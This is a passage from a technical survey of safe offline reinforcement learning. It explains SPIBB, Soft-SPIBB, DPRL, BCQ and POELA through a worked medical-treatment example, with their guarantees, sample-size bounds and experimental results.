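| N∧ | Rare treatments | Policy (A, B, C) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | none | (0, 0, 1) | 0.20 |
| 6 to 25 | C | (0, 0.95, 0.05) | 0.58 |
| 26 to 70 | B and C | (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.51 |
| 71 or more | all | (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.51 |

Any threshold from 6 to 25 works equally well here, but at 5 the program prescribes C to everybody.

Even a good threshold leaves some risk. In about a third of records, A's average exceeds B's, so SPIBB gives A a probability of 0.95 and the policy's value is 0.485, slightly below that of the doctors' policy. Averaged over both cases, SPIBB's value is about 0.55. Its improvement penalty has a standard deviation of 0.16, about five times that of RBI with limits of (0.5, 1.5), because SPIBB moves 0.70 of probability from A to B based on 25 patients.

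If ten treatments are equally common and each has ten thousand records, all ten pass the threshold, so SPIBB can give every patient the best one. A ratio limit would prevent this. In a state with only eight recorded visits, no treatment can reach the threshold of ten, so SPIBB keeps the doctors' probabilities exactly. RBI could still change those probabilities by up to half.

The two rules differ when a rare action looks bad. Suppose the five patients on C had done poorly, giving it an estimate of 0.1. Π_b would still prescribe C with probability 0.05 and would again be worth 0.58. Π≤b would reach B before C and give B all the probability, for a value of 0.60. Dropping C is right if its true value is 0.2. But even if its true value is 0.9, C has the lowest estimate of the three in about one record in six, and dropping it for B then lowers the policy's value from 0.615 to 0.60.

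So under Π≤b, weak evidence can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. This makes sense if the people who produced the record were competent, because the treatments they seldom chose are then mostly poor.

### Planning over several decisions

SPIBB can also learn without an explicit model, by changing the target towards which Q-learning moves its estimates. For a recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), the Π_b target is

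y = r + γ · [ Σ_rare β(a′|s′) · Q̂(s′,a′) + (Σ_other β(a′|s′)) · max_other Q̂(s′,a′) ].

The first sum runs over the rare actions in s′, and the second sum and the maximum run over the well-sampled ones. Laroche and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, these targets lead to the same Q-values as the model-based version.

Plan X, which leads to the state with treatments A, B and C, now gets the value 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.55, compared with 0.81 under ordinary Q-learning. The overestimate of C still adds about 0.03, but no more than that because C has a weight of only 0.05. The program therefore correctly chooses plan Y, which is worth 0.70.

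If Y were worth only 0.50, SPIBB would choose X, which is also correct, because X followed by the new policy is worth 0.52. Unlike RBI, SPIBB can take later improvements into account, because it evaluates and improves its policy repeatedly, and the rule keeps the poorly recorded actions from dominating the result. (Plans X and Y must themselves be well sampled for the program to choose freely between them.)

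### The guarantee and its proof

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the Π_b policy is worse than β by at most

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · log( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − Δ̂.

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is a bound on the absolute value of any return, and Δ̂ is the improvement over β that the model predicts. The first term allows for errors in the model. (The paper's main text prints the logarithm outside the root, but the version with the proof has it inside.)

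The proof starts from the well-sampled pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed frequencies of the next states are close to the true probabilities for all these pairs at once. For each pair, the absolute differences sum to at most ε, the square root in the formula. The factor 2^|S| counts the sets of states that could come next.

Nothing similar holds for rare pairs, so the proof does not treat them as separate decisions. It groups each well-sampled action with any rare actions β takes before the next well-sampled one, and treats the group as a single choice. Each choice therefore begins with an action that has at least N∧ records. Any policy that obeys Π_b is equivalent to a way of selecting among these choices, as is β. Errors in the model can change the value of such a policy by at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ). Counting this error once for the new policy and once for β gives the factor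 of 4.

In the example, the doctors and the new policy both prescribe C to 5% of patients, so C contributes the same amount to both values, whatever it is worth, and cancels out of the comparison. In the formula for the improvement penalty, C's term is zero because β − π is zero for C.

The proof requires that β produced the data, because otherwise rare actions would not occur at β's rate in the recorded stretches between well-sampled actions. The program also needs β's exact probabilities to copy them.

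Π≤b loses the guarantee because it allows policies that prescribe C less often than the doctors do. The guarantee covers only policies that choose among these stretches, which contain C at the doctors' rate. Whether dropping C is an improvement depends on how good C is, and the only evidence about that comes from five patients. Laroche and colleagues prove that the Π≤b algorithm converges, but offer no safety guarantee for it.

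### How many records the guarantee needs

Take a small problem with 25 states, 4 actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, and suppose the first term of ζ should be at most 0.1. Solving for the threshold gives

N∧ = 32V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · log( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) = 1,280,000 × 25.6 ≈ 33 million.

The program would need 33 million records of an action in a given state before it could freely change that action's probability there. Laroche and colleagues mostly report results for thresholds between 5 and 20 in their gridworld and random problems. With N∧ = 20, the first term is about 128, although two returns between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2. The term falls below 2 only at about 82,000 records per state-action pair.

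The theorem therefore doesn't establish how safe SPIBB is at the thresholds people use, so those thresholds have to be justified by experiments. The formula does show that, for a fixed V_max, the allowed loss grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), a common measure of how far ahead a program plans. Laroche and colleagues contrast this with methods that reweight recorded episodes by probability ratios, where the data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

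### Tests on grids and random problems

In the first test, a program moves across a 5 × 5 grid from one corner to the opposite one, where it receives a reward of 1. Each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, backwards 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. The baseline has a value of 0.4, and the best policy has a value of 0.6. For each dataset size, Laroche and colleagues did 100,000 runs, in which they generated a new dataset, trained every method on it and evaluated the resulting policies. They report the mean over all runs and the mean over the worst 1%. The second figure matters to anyone who has only one dataset and will use whatever policy it produces.

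Ordinary learning from the estimated model improved on the baseline on average, but sometimes produced disastrous policies even from large records. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that a large record may contain them only once or twice. If one of those actions happened to go well, the learned policy relied on it. Both SPIBB rules stayed at or above the baseline in the worst 1% of runs, except for Π_b with a low threshold and records of ten episodes. Π≤b did better than Π_b.

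The strongest competitor, RaMDP, subtracts κ/√N(s,a) from the reward of each action, which makes rarely tried actions look worse. With κ = 0.003, its mean performance matched that of Π≤b, though some runs on small datasets still performed poorly. With κ at 0.002 or less, it behaved much like ordinary learning, and with κ at 0.004 or more, it avoided the goal because the dataset had few visits there. Finding the right κ required searching with the true environment, which a real offline user does not have. SPIBB's user must also choose a threshold, but setting it too high only brings the policy closer to the baseline.

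The researchers also generated the records with uniformly random moves while SPIBB still copied the original baseline. This breaks an assumption of the proof, but SPIBB still clearly outperformed the other methods. It was no longer completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and there were at most 20 episodes. Π_b was now slightly better than Π≤b. Dropping rare actions is justified when a competent policy made the record, because those actions are probably poor, but in a random record an action's rarity is unrelated to its quality.

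A second set of tests used randomly generated problems with four actions per state, each leading to one of four possible next states. (The main text gives 50 states and the appendix 25.) The researchers varied the baseline from slightly better than random to nearly optimal. When its performance was only 10% of the way from random to optimal, ordinary learning and RaMDP did best both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets because it kept copying the baseline's poor decisions until it had enough data to replace them, but it caught up on larger datasets.

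With a baseline at 90% of the distance from random to optimal play, Π≤b had the highest mean, and Laroche and colleagues judged only the SPIBB methods safe in the worst 1% of runs. They use "safe" loosely, since they call a score of −0.5 good on a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the optimum. That score is a small loss, 5% of the distance from random to optimal play. They add that the theorem predicts such a loss, but with the threshold of 10 used in these tests, the theorem allows a loss of any size.

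### The helicopter task

Counting how often an action was tried in a state doesn't work when states are continuous, because no two patients have exactly the same blood pressure and history. In a simulated helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. Each recorded case of the same action adds 1 minus its distance from the current state, or nothing if the distance is more than 1. The helicopter's position ranges from 0 to 1 in each direction, so a case recorded half the map away still counts as half a record if the velocities match. A pseudo-count made up of such distant cases is much weaker evidence than an equal count of records from the current state.

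The program chooses among nine combinations of thrust and receives a reward for landing near a target. The baseline was a partly trained DQN (a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network), and the researchers made its choices more random. They generated 20 datasets of each size and trained each method 15 times on each dataset.

Ordinary DQN did much worse than the baseline on average, and the mean of its worst 10% of runs was the lowest possible score. With the SPIBB target, the overall mean beat the baseline for every threshold from 1 upwards, and the mean of the worst 10% also beat it once the threshold reached 8. In an earlier trial on a single dataset, DQN learned very different policies depending on the random seed, while SPIBB gave stable results from a threshold of 4. Training on the same dataset can therefore produce bad policies by chance, and copying the baseline for rare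 actions reduced this risk too.

SPIBB was less useful on less noisy tasks, where the baseline was more effective and harder to improve on.

### Soft-SPIBB

A threshold of ten treats a treatment with nine patients as unknown and one with ten as known. In Soft-SPIBB, Nadjahi and colleagues replaced this jump with a budget for each state:

Σ e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − β(a|s)| ≤ ε.

The error function e(s,a) is proportional to 1/√N(s,a), so changing the probability of a rarely recorded action uses more of the budget. The original Π_b rule is the special case where e is infinite for rare actions and ε/2 for all others. Absolute changes in probability sum to at most 2, so changes among the well-sampled actions can never exceed the budget.

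The budget can allow a change that the threshold would prevent. With the standard errors of A, B and C as e and a budget of ε = 0.1, moving probability from A to B uses 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32 of the budget per unit moved, for an estimated gain of 0.1. Moving it from A to C uses 0.57 per unit for an estimated gain of 0.4, which is a larger estimated gain for the same budget. The program therefore moves about 0.18 from A to C. C's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.23, and the true value falls from 0.51 to 0.46. A smaller budget would reduce this loss, along with any gain the method might make elsewhere.

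Nadjahi and colleagues give two proofs that Soft-SPIBB is safe. The first follows from the formula for the improvement penalty. If every Q-value error is at most e(s,a) · V_max, the budget limits the penalty in each state to εV_max. Summed over discounted visits, the loss is at most εV_max/(1 − γ). This bound requires the new policy's estimated value to be at least as high as β's in every state if all later decisions follow β. One round of improvement ensures this, but later rounds rank actions by the new policy's Q-values, so the condition can fail.

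The second proof, which covers several rounds, assumes that uncertainty does not grow too fast from one step to the next. When β chooses the next action, the expected error bound at the next state and action must be at most κ times the current bound, where κ is below 1/γ.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, show that this assumption fails in very simple cases. Suppose a treatment has 100 records and leads with equal probability to one of two states. Each state has about 50 records, so its error bound is √2, or 1.41, times as large. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of less than 1.053. More possible outcomes split the records further, and with n equally likely outcomes the factor is at least √n. On the random problems that Nadjahi and colleagues used, Scholl and colleagues found no baseline and dataset that satisfied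 the assumption for any discount factor above 0.6.

Scholl and colleagues also changed the one-round proof, which relies on Hoeffding's inequality. This inequality limits how far an average of independent quantities strays from its expected value. They could not see how to apply it to Q-values computed from an estimated model, so they used plain averages of recorded returns. Their version, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, also requires the new policy to be at least as good as β in every state according to these averages. If the returns are independent, the loss is then at most εG_max/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1 − δ, where G_max bounds the absolute value of any return.

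| Method | Limit on uncertain actions | Proven safe |
|---|---|---|
| Π_b-SPIBB | probability stays at β | yes |
| Π≤b-SPIBB | probability may fall but not rise | no |
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB | budget for all changes | no |
| Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | same budget, and must look no worse than β | yes |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | budget for increases only | no |

Scholl and colleagues compared these methods over 10,000 runs on random problems and on Wet Chicken, a simulated river where a boat earns more for staying close to a waterfall but must not go over. Of the five methods, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which has no guarantee, had the best mean and the best worst 1% of runs on both tasks. Approx-Soft-SPIBB came next, slightly ahead of the version with a proven guarantee, and the two original SPIBB rules came last. Methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions, such as RaMDP, had higher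 means than the SPIBB methods but generally did worse in the worst 1% of runs, especially on small records.

The researchers tuned each method on the task itself, which favours methods with more room for adjustment. The settings that gave these results also made the guarantees meaningless. For the proven soft method, they chose δ = 1, which corresponds to zero confidence.

Scholl and colleagues then tried settings that would make the guarantees meaningful. On Wet Chicken, where the baseline scored 29.5, they wanted a guarantee that the loss would be at most 8. With δ = 0.05, the formula for Π_b-SPIBB then requires about 2.07 million records per pair. They give 1,832,114, which corresponds to δ = 0.95. They left the method out of the test because it would just copy the baseline with any reasonable number of records.

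Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB could run, and with a record of 5,000 steps its worst 1% of runs averaged 29.6, about the same as the baseline. With a million steps they averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with an error function that also uses the measured variance of the returns. The best policy in this environment scores 43.1. The guaranteed minimum was 21.5 throughout, and no run fell below it. That minimum was far below the actual results, even in a problem with only 25 states.

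### Tighter sample bounds

The largest part of the logarithm in the SPIBB formula comes from 2^|S|, which allows for any state to follow any other. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this factor by splitting each transition into a chain of yes-or-no outcomes. For example, a patient either moves to state 1 or does not. If not, the patient either moves to state 2 or does not, and so on. The chain gives every next state the same probability as before, but each step has only two outcomes, which are easier to estimate. This reduces the logarithm to log(8|S|²|A|²/δ).

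The chain appears only in the proof, so the SPIBB algorithm stays the same. In the earlier example with 25 states, the required threshold falls from 33 million to about 18 million. A second bound, which starts from a uniform prior over each unknown probability, lowers it to about 13 million. The reduction grows with the number of states, because the old threshold rises roughly in proportion to that number and the new ones rise only with its logarithm.

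Since these thresholds are still impractical, Wienhöft and colleagues tested the idea indirectly. They ran SPIBB with a small conventional threshold and calculated the allowed loss under the old formula. They then ran it again with the lower threshold that gave the same allowed loss under a new formula. In the gridworld, the version using the second bound began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. This shows that lower thresholds can work well in practice, but the allowed loss in both cases was too large to offer real protection.

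### Decision Points RL

Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, get a much tighter bound by limiting the program to fewer changes. Their method, Decision Points RL (DPRL), allows an action only if it has at least N∧ records and its average return is at least the average return of all recorded visits to the state. The program chooses the best qualifying action, or defers to the doctors if none qualifies.

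The average return over all 100 patients is 0.545. A falls below this at 0.5, B exceeds it at 0.6, and C has only five records, fewer than the required N∧ = 10. DPRL therefore prescribes B to every patient, which is the best policy and has a value of 0.60. Π≤b can also drop C, but it has to judge C on five patients, whereas DPRL only compares B's average over 25 patients with the average over all 100. DPRL also doesn't need to know β, because it never has to reproduce the doctors' probabilities. When it has no better treatment to offer, it leaves the decision to the doctors.

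Sharma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

V_max/(1 − γ) · √( (1/N∧) · log( C(N∧)/δ ) ),

where C(N∧) is the number of state-action pairs with at least N∧ records. Even if all 100 pairs in the earlier example qualify, an allowed loss of 0.1 requires about 300,000 records per pair, less than a hundredth of SPIBB's 33 million. Adding states that the doctors hardly ever visit does not loosen the bound.

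The drawback is that DPRL only considers actions that already do well under the doctors' present policy. So if plan Y were worth 0.50, DPRL would miss plan X, as RBI would, but SPIBB would find it.

In tests on a 10 × 10 grid, an expert acted perfectly except in a few states, where it chose the worst action 90% of the time. DPRL did better than the other methods in the worst runs and matched them on average. This setup suits DPRL well because the expert made a small number of frequent, obvious mistakes, which are the kind DPRL can detect. DPRL also learned good policies for several Atari games from 100,000 recorded steps by an expert that took the worst action half the time.

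For continuous states, DPRL counts recorded cases within a fixed distance and averages their returns. Sharma and colleagues applied it to intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, requiring at least 50 similar cases. The policy deferred to the clinicians more than 95% of the time, so it proposed few enough changes for a doctor to review. Of the methods tested, only DPRL had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' own decisions. But the researchers estimated these values from the old records and did not try the policy on patients.

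## BCQ and the exclusion of rarely taken actions

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) excludes rarely taken actions altogether and chooses freely among the rest. A policy learned with BCQ would therefore never use a rare treatment, whereas one learned with SPIBB would use it as often as the doctors did. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced BCQ in the same paper in which they showed that DDPG failed on three kinds of data recorded from other agents.

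The failure occurred even with the noisiest and most varied of these records. Good coverage prevented it only on much simpler tasks. DDPG learned to swing up a pendulum and to reach with a two-jointed arm from just 5,000 random steps.

### Learning only from recorded actions

A batch-constrained policy is designed to choose actions close to those in the dataset, reach states that the dataset covers, and earn a high value. Staying close to the recorded actions takes priority, because the algorithm cannot estimate where an unfamiliar action leads or what it is worth.

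In a problem with finitely many states and actions, this needs only a small change to Q-learning. The target becomes

y = r + γ · max Q̂(s′,a′), where the maximum runs only over actions that the record contains in s′.

Fujimoto and colleagues show why excluding rarely taken actions matters with an example that has two states and two actions. Only action 1 in the first state earns a reward, which is 1. The data contain the best decision for each state, recorded once: action 1 in the first, and action 0 in the second, which leads back to the first. An older technique, kernel-based reinforcement learning, estimates an action's value from recorded cases of the same action in similar states. Because each action was recorded only once, the technique assigns action 1 the value 1/(1 − γ²) in both states and action 0 the value γ/(1 − γ²). It therefore always chooses action 1, even in the second state,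 where that action earns nothing. A policy restricted to the actions recorded in each state has to take action 0 in the second state, which is correct.

The restricted rule has a guarantee for deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same result, so one record of the action shows all its immediate consequences. If every recorded next state also has a recorded action or ends the episode, the rule finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that this policy matches or beats the behaviour policy from any recorded state, but this assumes that the record contains every action the behaviour policy might take. If the doctors' best treatment is missing from the record, their policy can be better than the learned one.

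The guarantee doesn't help with treatments A, B and C, whose results vary from patient to patient. C has five records, so the rule allows it, and the program would prescribe C to every patient, just as the greedy policy does. The program needs a stricter test than whether an action appears in the record at all.

### Proposing, adjusting and choosing actions

A robot's action is usually a list of real numbers, such as the torque on each joint, and hardly any such list occurs twice in a record. The continuous version of BCQ therefore learns to generate actions that resemble the recorded ones. It chooses an action in three steps:

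1. A generative model proposes ten actions for the current state.
2. A second network adjusts each proposal by at most Φ in each dimension.
3. The program takes the adjusted proposal with the highest Q̂.

The generative model is a variational autoencoder. During training, one part compresses a recorded state and action into a short random code, and another part reconstructs the action from the state and the code. After training, the second part takes a state and a random code and produces a new action similar to the recorded ones. BCQ clips these random codes to a narrow range around zero, which makes unusual actions less likely.

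The adjusting network learns to change proposed actions so that their Q̂ rises. This can improve the proposals, but it can also move them toward actions that Q̂ overrates. The range Φ limits the size of each change, and so limits the harm from these errors. BCQ imitates the record when it uses one proposal and Φ = 0, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning when it uses very many proposals and Φ is as wide as the whole range of actions.

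BCQ also trains two value networks and computes its target from both:

y = r + γ · max [ 0.75 · min(Q̂₁, Q̂₂) + 0.25 · max(Q̂₁, Q̂₂) ],

where the outer maximum runs over the adjusted proposals in s′. If both networks estimate 0.6, the proposal counts as 0.6. If one estimates 0.9 and the other 0.5, it also counts as 0.6, although their average is 0.7. Disagreement thus lowers the value of a proposal, and networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar states.

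Choosing the best of n proposals also limits the probability ratio. If the generator reproduces β exactly, an action appears among n proposals with probability 1 − (1 − β)ⁿ, which is at most nβ. Without adjustments, the policy therefore makes no action more than n times as likely as β does. This limit is loose when n is ten. Among ten draws from the doctors' treatments, C appears 40% of the time, and the program chooses it whenever it appears. The resulting policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.03, 0.57 and 0.40. Its true value is 0.44, below the doctors' 0.51.

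### Tests on simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues ran BCQ on the three kinds of record on which DDPG had failed, using simulated walking, hopping and running robots. They added a fourth record of 100,000 steps by an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise in its other actions. BCQ was the only method to match or beat the policy that produced the record in every test, and its value estimates stayed stable. Plain imitation did best on the expert's clean record. On the noisy expert's record, imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly, while BCQ clearly outperformed the noisy expert.

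BCQ's results on the noisy dataset are the best evidence that it does more than copy the actions in its data. Its generator learned from both good and bad actions, so the value networks had to select the good ones.

Widening Φ on the clean expert record lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable, which supports the explanation that the limit itself prevents the failure. The researchers also trained four or ten value networks and chose the actions on which the networks agreed most. This stabilised the values but did not keep the policy to the expert's actions, and it performed worse than BCQ.

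With slightly different settings, some BCQ runs on the running robot became unstable after 750,000 or more training steps. The researchers suspected that the generator had begun to propose actions unlike those in the record. If so, BCQ has the same weakness as RBI, which cannot enforce its limits correctly when its estimate of β is wrong.

### The threshold for discrete actions

With a short list of possible actions, a network can estimate the probability of each one directly, so the program has no need for random proposals. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, replaced them with a threshold τ. The program may choose action a only if

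β(a|s) / max β(a′|s) > τ,

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ in s. It takes the allowed action with the highest Q̂, and applies the same restriction when it computes training targets.

BCQ gives every action a lower limit of 0, and an upper limit of 1 if the action passes the test or 0 if it fails. If τ is below 1, the most common action always passes, so at least one policy satisfies the limits. The doctors' own policy does not, because it sometimes prescribes C, which BCQ excludes. RBI and SPIBB, by contrast, always allow the program to keep β.

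B is 0.25/0.70 = 0.36 times as common as A, and C is 0.05/0.70 = 0.07 times as common. The researchers used τ = 0.3, which allows A and B and excludes C. The program then always prescribes B because it has a higher estimate than A. The value is 0.60 whether C is truly good or bad, and it would still be 0.60 if C's estimate were 900.

| τ | Allowed | Policy | Value if C is worth 0.2 | Value if C is worth 0.9 |
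|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.07 | A, B, C | always C | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.08 to 0.35 | A, B | always B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.36 to just below 1 | A | always A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Doctors' policy | – | mixed | 0.51 | 0.545 |

As τ approaches 0, BCQ becomes ordinary Q-learning. With exact frequencies, τ = 0 would still exclude a treatment that no doctor had ever prescribed, but a network normally gives every action a small positive probability, so nothing is excluded. As τ approaches 1, only the most common action remains. This is a kind of imitation, but it prescribes A to every patient, whereas a copy of the doctors would prescribe A to 70%. Here it does slightly worse than copying the doctors, but it would do better than copying them if their rarer choices were mostly mistakes.

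The threshold also keeps C's estimate from affecting earlier decisions. Plan X gets the value 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is what X followed by B is worth. The program therefore chooses plan Y if Y is worth 0.70, and X if Y is worth 0.50.

### From rare to certain

A ratio limit of 2 would cap the probability of B at 0.50, whereas the threshold lets it rise to 1. If A still had a probability of 0.70 but B had 0.22, B would just pass the threshold, and the program could prescribe it to everybody. At 0.20, B would fail, and nobody would receive it.

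The largest possible increase in an action's probability grows with the number of actions. If 17 of 18 actions are equally common and the last is just over 0.3 times as common as each of them, its probability is about 0.017. BCQ could choose it every time, making it almost 58 times as likely.

This freedom brings back some of the risk that RBI was designed to avoid. When a policy always takes one action, its improvement penalty has a standard deviation of σ · √((1 − β)/(N_s β)), assuming independent errors. For B this is 0.17, close to SPIBB's 0.16 and almost six times the 0.03 of RBI with limits of (0.5, 1.5). In about a third of records, A's average exceeds B's, and BCQ's policy gives everybody A. Averaged over both outcomes, its policy is worth about 0.57, still more than the doctors' 0.51 or SPIBB's 0.55. BCQ does better than SPIBB because it excludes C, which is bad in this version of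 the example.

The threshold measures how common an action is relative to the most common one, which can be a poor guide to how much evidence there is about it. If doctors had spread 100 patients evenly over twenty treatments, all twenty would pass, although each estimate would rest on only five patients. BCQ would act on the highest estimate, which would probably be a large overestimate, while SPIBB with a threshold of ten patients would keep the doctors' probabilities. If the original record had 100,000 visits instead of 100, C would have about 5,000 patients and an excellent estimate, but BCQ would still exclude it.

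Chance also affects which actions pass the threshold. If doctors' true rates of prescribing A and B are 0.70 and 0.25, B's frequency will be at most 0.3 times A's in roughly a quarter of datasets of 100 patients. BCQ would then prescribe A to every patient.

### Results on Atari games

Fujimoto and colleagues compared the threshold version with other algorithms on nine Atari games. They trained a DQN agent online for 10 million steps, then used it, with added random moves, to record another 10 million steps for the offline learners. The agent acted at random a fifth of the time in 80% of episodes and almost never in the rest.

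BCQ scored higher than every other offline method in all nine games. Ordinary DQN did poorly, as did two variants, REM and QR-DQN, which had succeeded offline in earlier work by Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi. That work used 50 million steps from an agent's whole training history, which contained the choices of many policies, whereas the data here came from only one. KL-Control, which penalises departures from β, often started well and then failed as its value estimates diverged.

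On most games, however, BCQ performed only as well as the DQN agent did without its random moves. The researchers described this as closer to robust imitation than to true offline reinforcement learning.

The way they made the record probably explains much of this result. Across all episodes, the agent acted at random about 16% of the time. In a game with four actions, its preferred action had a probability of about 0.88 and each of the others about 0.04. Each of the others was therefore only about 0.05 times as likely as the preferred one, far below the threshold of 0.3. With a perfect estimate of β, BCQ would have allowed only the preferred action in every state, and its policy would have been the agent's policy without the random actions. BCQ could do better than that only where the network's estimate of β was spread over several actions. The test therefore shows that a threshold can remove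 random mistakes from a record, but it gives little evidence about how well BCQ chooses among several common actions, as it has to do with A and B.

### When a threshold beats imitation

In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) asked when learning from rewards is better than copying a good record. The behavioural cloning they analysed copies the recorded action frequencies in states that appear in the record and acts at random elsewhere. They found that no method can reliably do better than this if the record comes from an optimal policy and nothing else is known about the environment. The loss then comes entirely from states missing from the record, where there are no action frequencies to apply a threshold to.

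The comparison changes if most decisions don't need to be precise. A robot crossing a wide hall can take many routes, but it must steer precisely through a narrow door. Kumar and colleagues call states like the one at the door critical. A state is non-critical if a large set of actions have values within ε/H of the best and all other actions are clearly worse. Here ε is a small tolerance and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective length of the task. In a non-critical state, a learner can quickly tell from rewards which actions are good enough. Cloning ignores rewards, so it repeats the expert's occasional bad choices.

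Their theorem assumes that every policy spends at most a fraction 1/H of its time in critical states, or roughly one critical decision per task, and that states appear in the records as often as the optimal policy would visit them. Under these assumptions, a policy-constraint method is at least as good as cloning, up to constant factors. The method sets a threshold on the share of all records that show a given action in a given state, and also penalizes actions with few records. In non-critical states, its chance of a bad choice shrinks exponentially with the number of records N, while cloning's shrinks only in proportion to 1/N.

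The theorem only weakly supports the threshold itself. The proof requires every action to appear several times in every state, so a low threshold excludes nothing and the result comes from the penalty. The proof also requires the recorded actions to be so close to optimal that fewer than one wrong action is expected in all N records. These two conditions can hardly both hold unless nearly every action is optimal.

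Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on 10 × 10 grids in which one state, several states, or every state was critical. Cloning did best with a record of optimal play. When the record came from the same optimal policy but with different starting positions, the policy-constraint method did much better than cloning. Its advantage grew as the researchers mixed more random moves into the record.

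In the medical example, the threshold beats cloning by 0.60 to 0.51 because the doctors often prescribe B, which is better than their usual choice. If they always prescribed B, the two methods would perform equally well. If they prescribed B 95% of the time and slipped otherwise, cloning would repeat the slips, with a 64% chance of at least one over twenty visits. A threshold would remove them all, which matters more if a single slip can ruin the outcome.

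### Actions taken for similar patients

Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, found a different problem with thresholds while searching for policies in medical records. They judged each candidate policy by a weighted average of the recorded patients' outcomes:

V̂(π) = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where Rᵢ is patient i's total reward and wᵢ is the product of the probability ratios over that patient's visits. A program that maximises this estimate can cheat. If a very sick patient did badly, the program can choose a treatment that this patient did not receive. The patient's weight falls to zero, and the bad outcome disappears from the average.

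Liu and colleagues give an example in which the right action yields a reward of 1 for half the patients. For the other half, the best possible reward is −1 and many actions yield −5. The best policy therefore has an average value of 0. A policy that avoids every recorded action with a bad result gets an estimated value of 1, although it may give the second group treatments that yield −5. Testing the policy on held-out patients may not reveal the error, because the sickest patients can be left out of that average too.

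A threshold on β does not close this gap, because even with the exact β, a treatment that doctors use fairly often may be missing from the records of particular patients, and choosing it removes those patients from the evaluation. In practice, the program also has to estimate β by generalising from other patients. That estimate may be too high for some treatments, which lets the program drop difficult patients from its evaluation, and too low for others, which rules out reasonable choices.

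Their method, POELA, allows a treatment only if the record shows it for a similar patient:

A(s) = { a : some recorded pair (s′, a) has distance(s, s′) ≤ δ }.

The researchers chose a fixed distance δ rather than a fixed number of neighbours because a patient's nearest neighbours may still be very different from that patient. They prove that, for any single visit, the weights of the recorded patients within δ of a given patient sum to at least 1 − δL|A|. Here L is the most that the policy's probability for an action can change per unit of distance, and |A| is the number of actions. If δL|A| is below 1, a group of similar patients therefore always keeps some weight in the estimate. This condition is demanding, because with 25 treatments no probability may change by as much as 0.04 across the distance δ.

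The rule excludes only treatments with no nearby evidence, so it does not exclude C, which five patients in the same state received. For treatments with weak evidence, POELA relies on a separate penalty for high-variance estimates. With a penalty of one standard error, C would still rank first among the three treatments, at 0.45 against 0.40 for B and 0.38 for A.

Liu and colleagues first tested POELA on a simulator of brain tumours, where a doctor decides each month whether to give chemotherapy. The recorded policy followed a fixed nine-month schedule 70% of the time and otherwise chose at random, so the two options had probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15. A threshold on β therefore either excludes neither option, if it is below 0.15, or leaves only the fixed schedule, if it is above. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best policy from online learning scores 100, the fixed schedule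 scored 68, the threshold method 77 and POELA 96. Estimates from the validation data also overstated the scores of the threshold method's policies by 16 points.

BCQ scored only 14. Its Bellman targets assume that the recorded state contains everything relevant to the future, which was untrue in this simulator. When the researchers added the missing information and changed the reward to match, BCQ reached 83 and POELA 90.

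They then used the records of 14,971 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each state had 44 features, and the program chose among 25 treatments at up to 20 steps. The table gives the estimated scores on held-out patients. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate.

| Method | Estimated score | Bootstrap interval | Effective sample size |
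|---|---|---|---|
| POELA | 92.3 | 90.9–95.8 | 437 |
| Threshold on estimated β | 90.2 | 87.2–93.3 | 298 |
| Variance penalty alone | 86.9 | 83.5–89.7 | 289 |
| BCQ | 25.6 | 7.9–41.9 | 207 |
| Clinicians | 81.1 | 79.8–82.2 | 2,995 |

POELA had the highest estimate, and that estimate was based on more of the recorded patients. For the patients who were sickest at the start, POELA stayed closer to the clinicians' choices than the other methods did, which suggests that it was not avoiding those patients. But its interval overlaps the threshold method's, and both scores come from old records, not from treating patients. The lead also depends on how the researchers estimated β. It was 2.1 points when they averaged over the 100 nearest patients, 2.0 with an ordinary neural network, and 0.9 with a network that took account of each patient's history.

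## BEAR and limits on continuous actions

BCQ's threshold works for a short list of treatments, but it is harder to apply when the action is a number, such as a drug dose, or a list of numbers, such as the torques on a robot's joints. In a 2019 paper, Kumar and colleagues proposed BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), an early attempt to let a policy choose freely among all the continuous actions that the behaviour policy might plausibly take. Later methods differ mainly in how they decide which actions are plausible.

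### Probability densities

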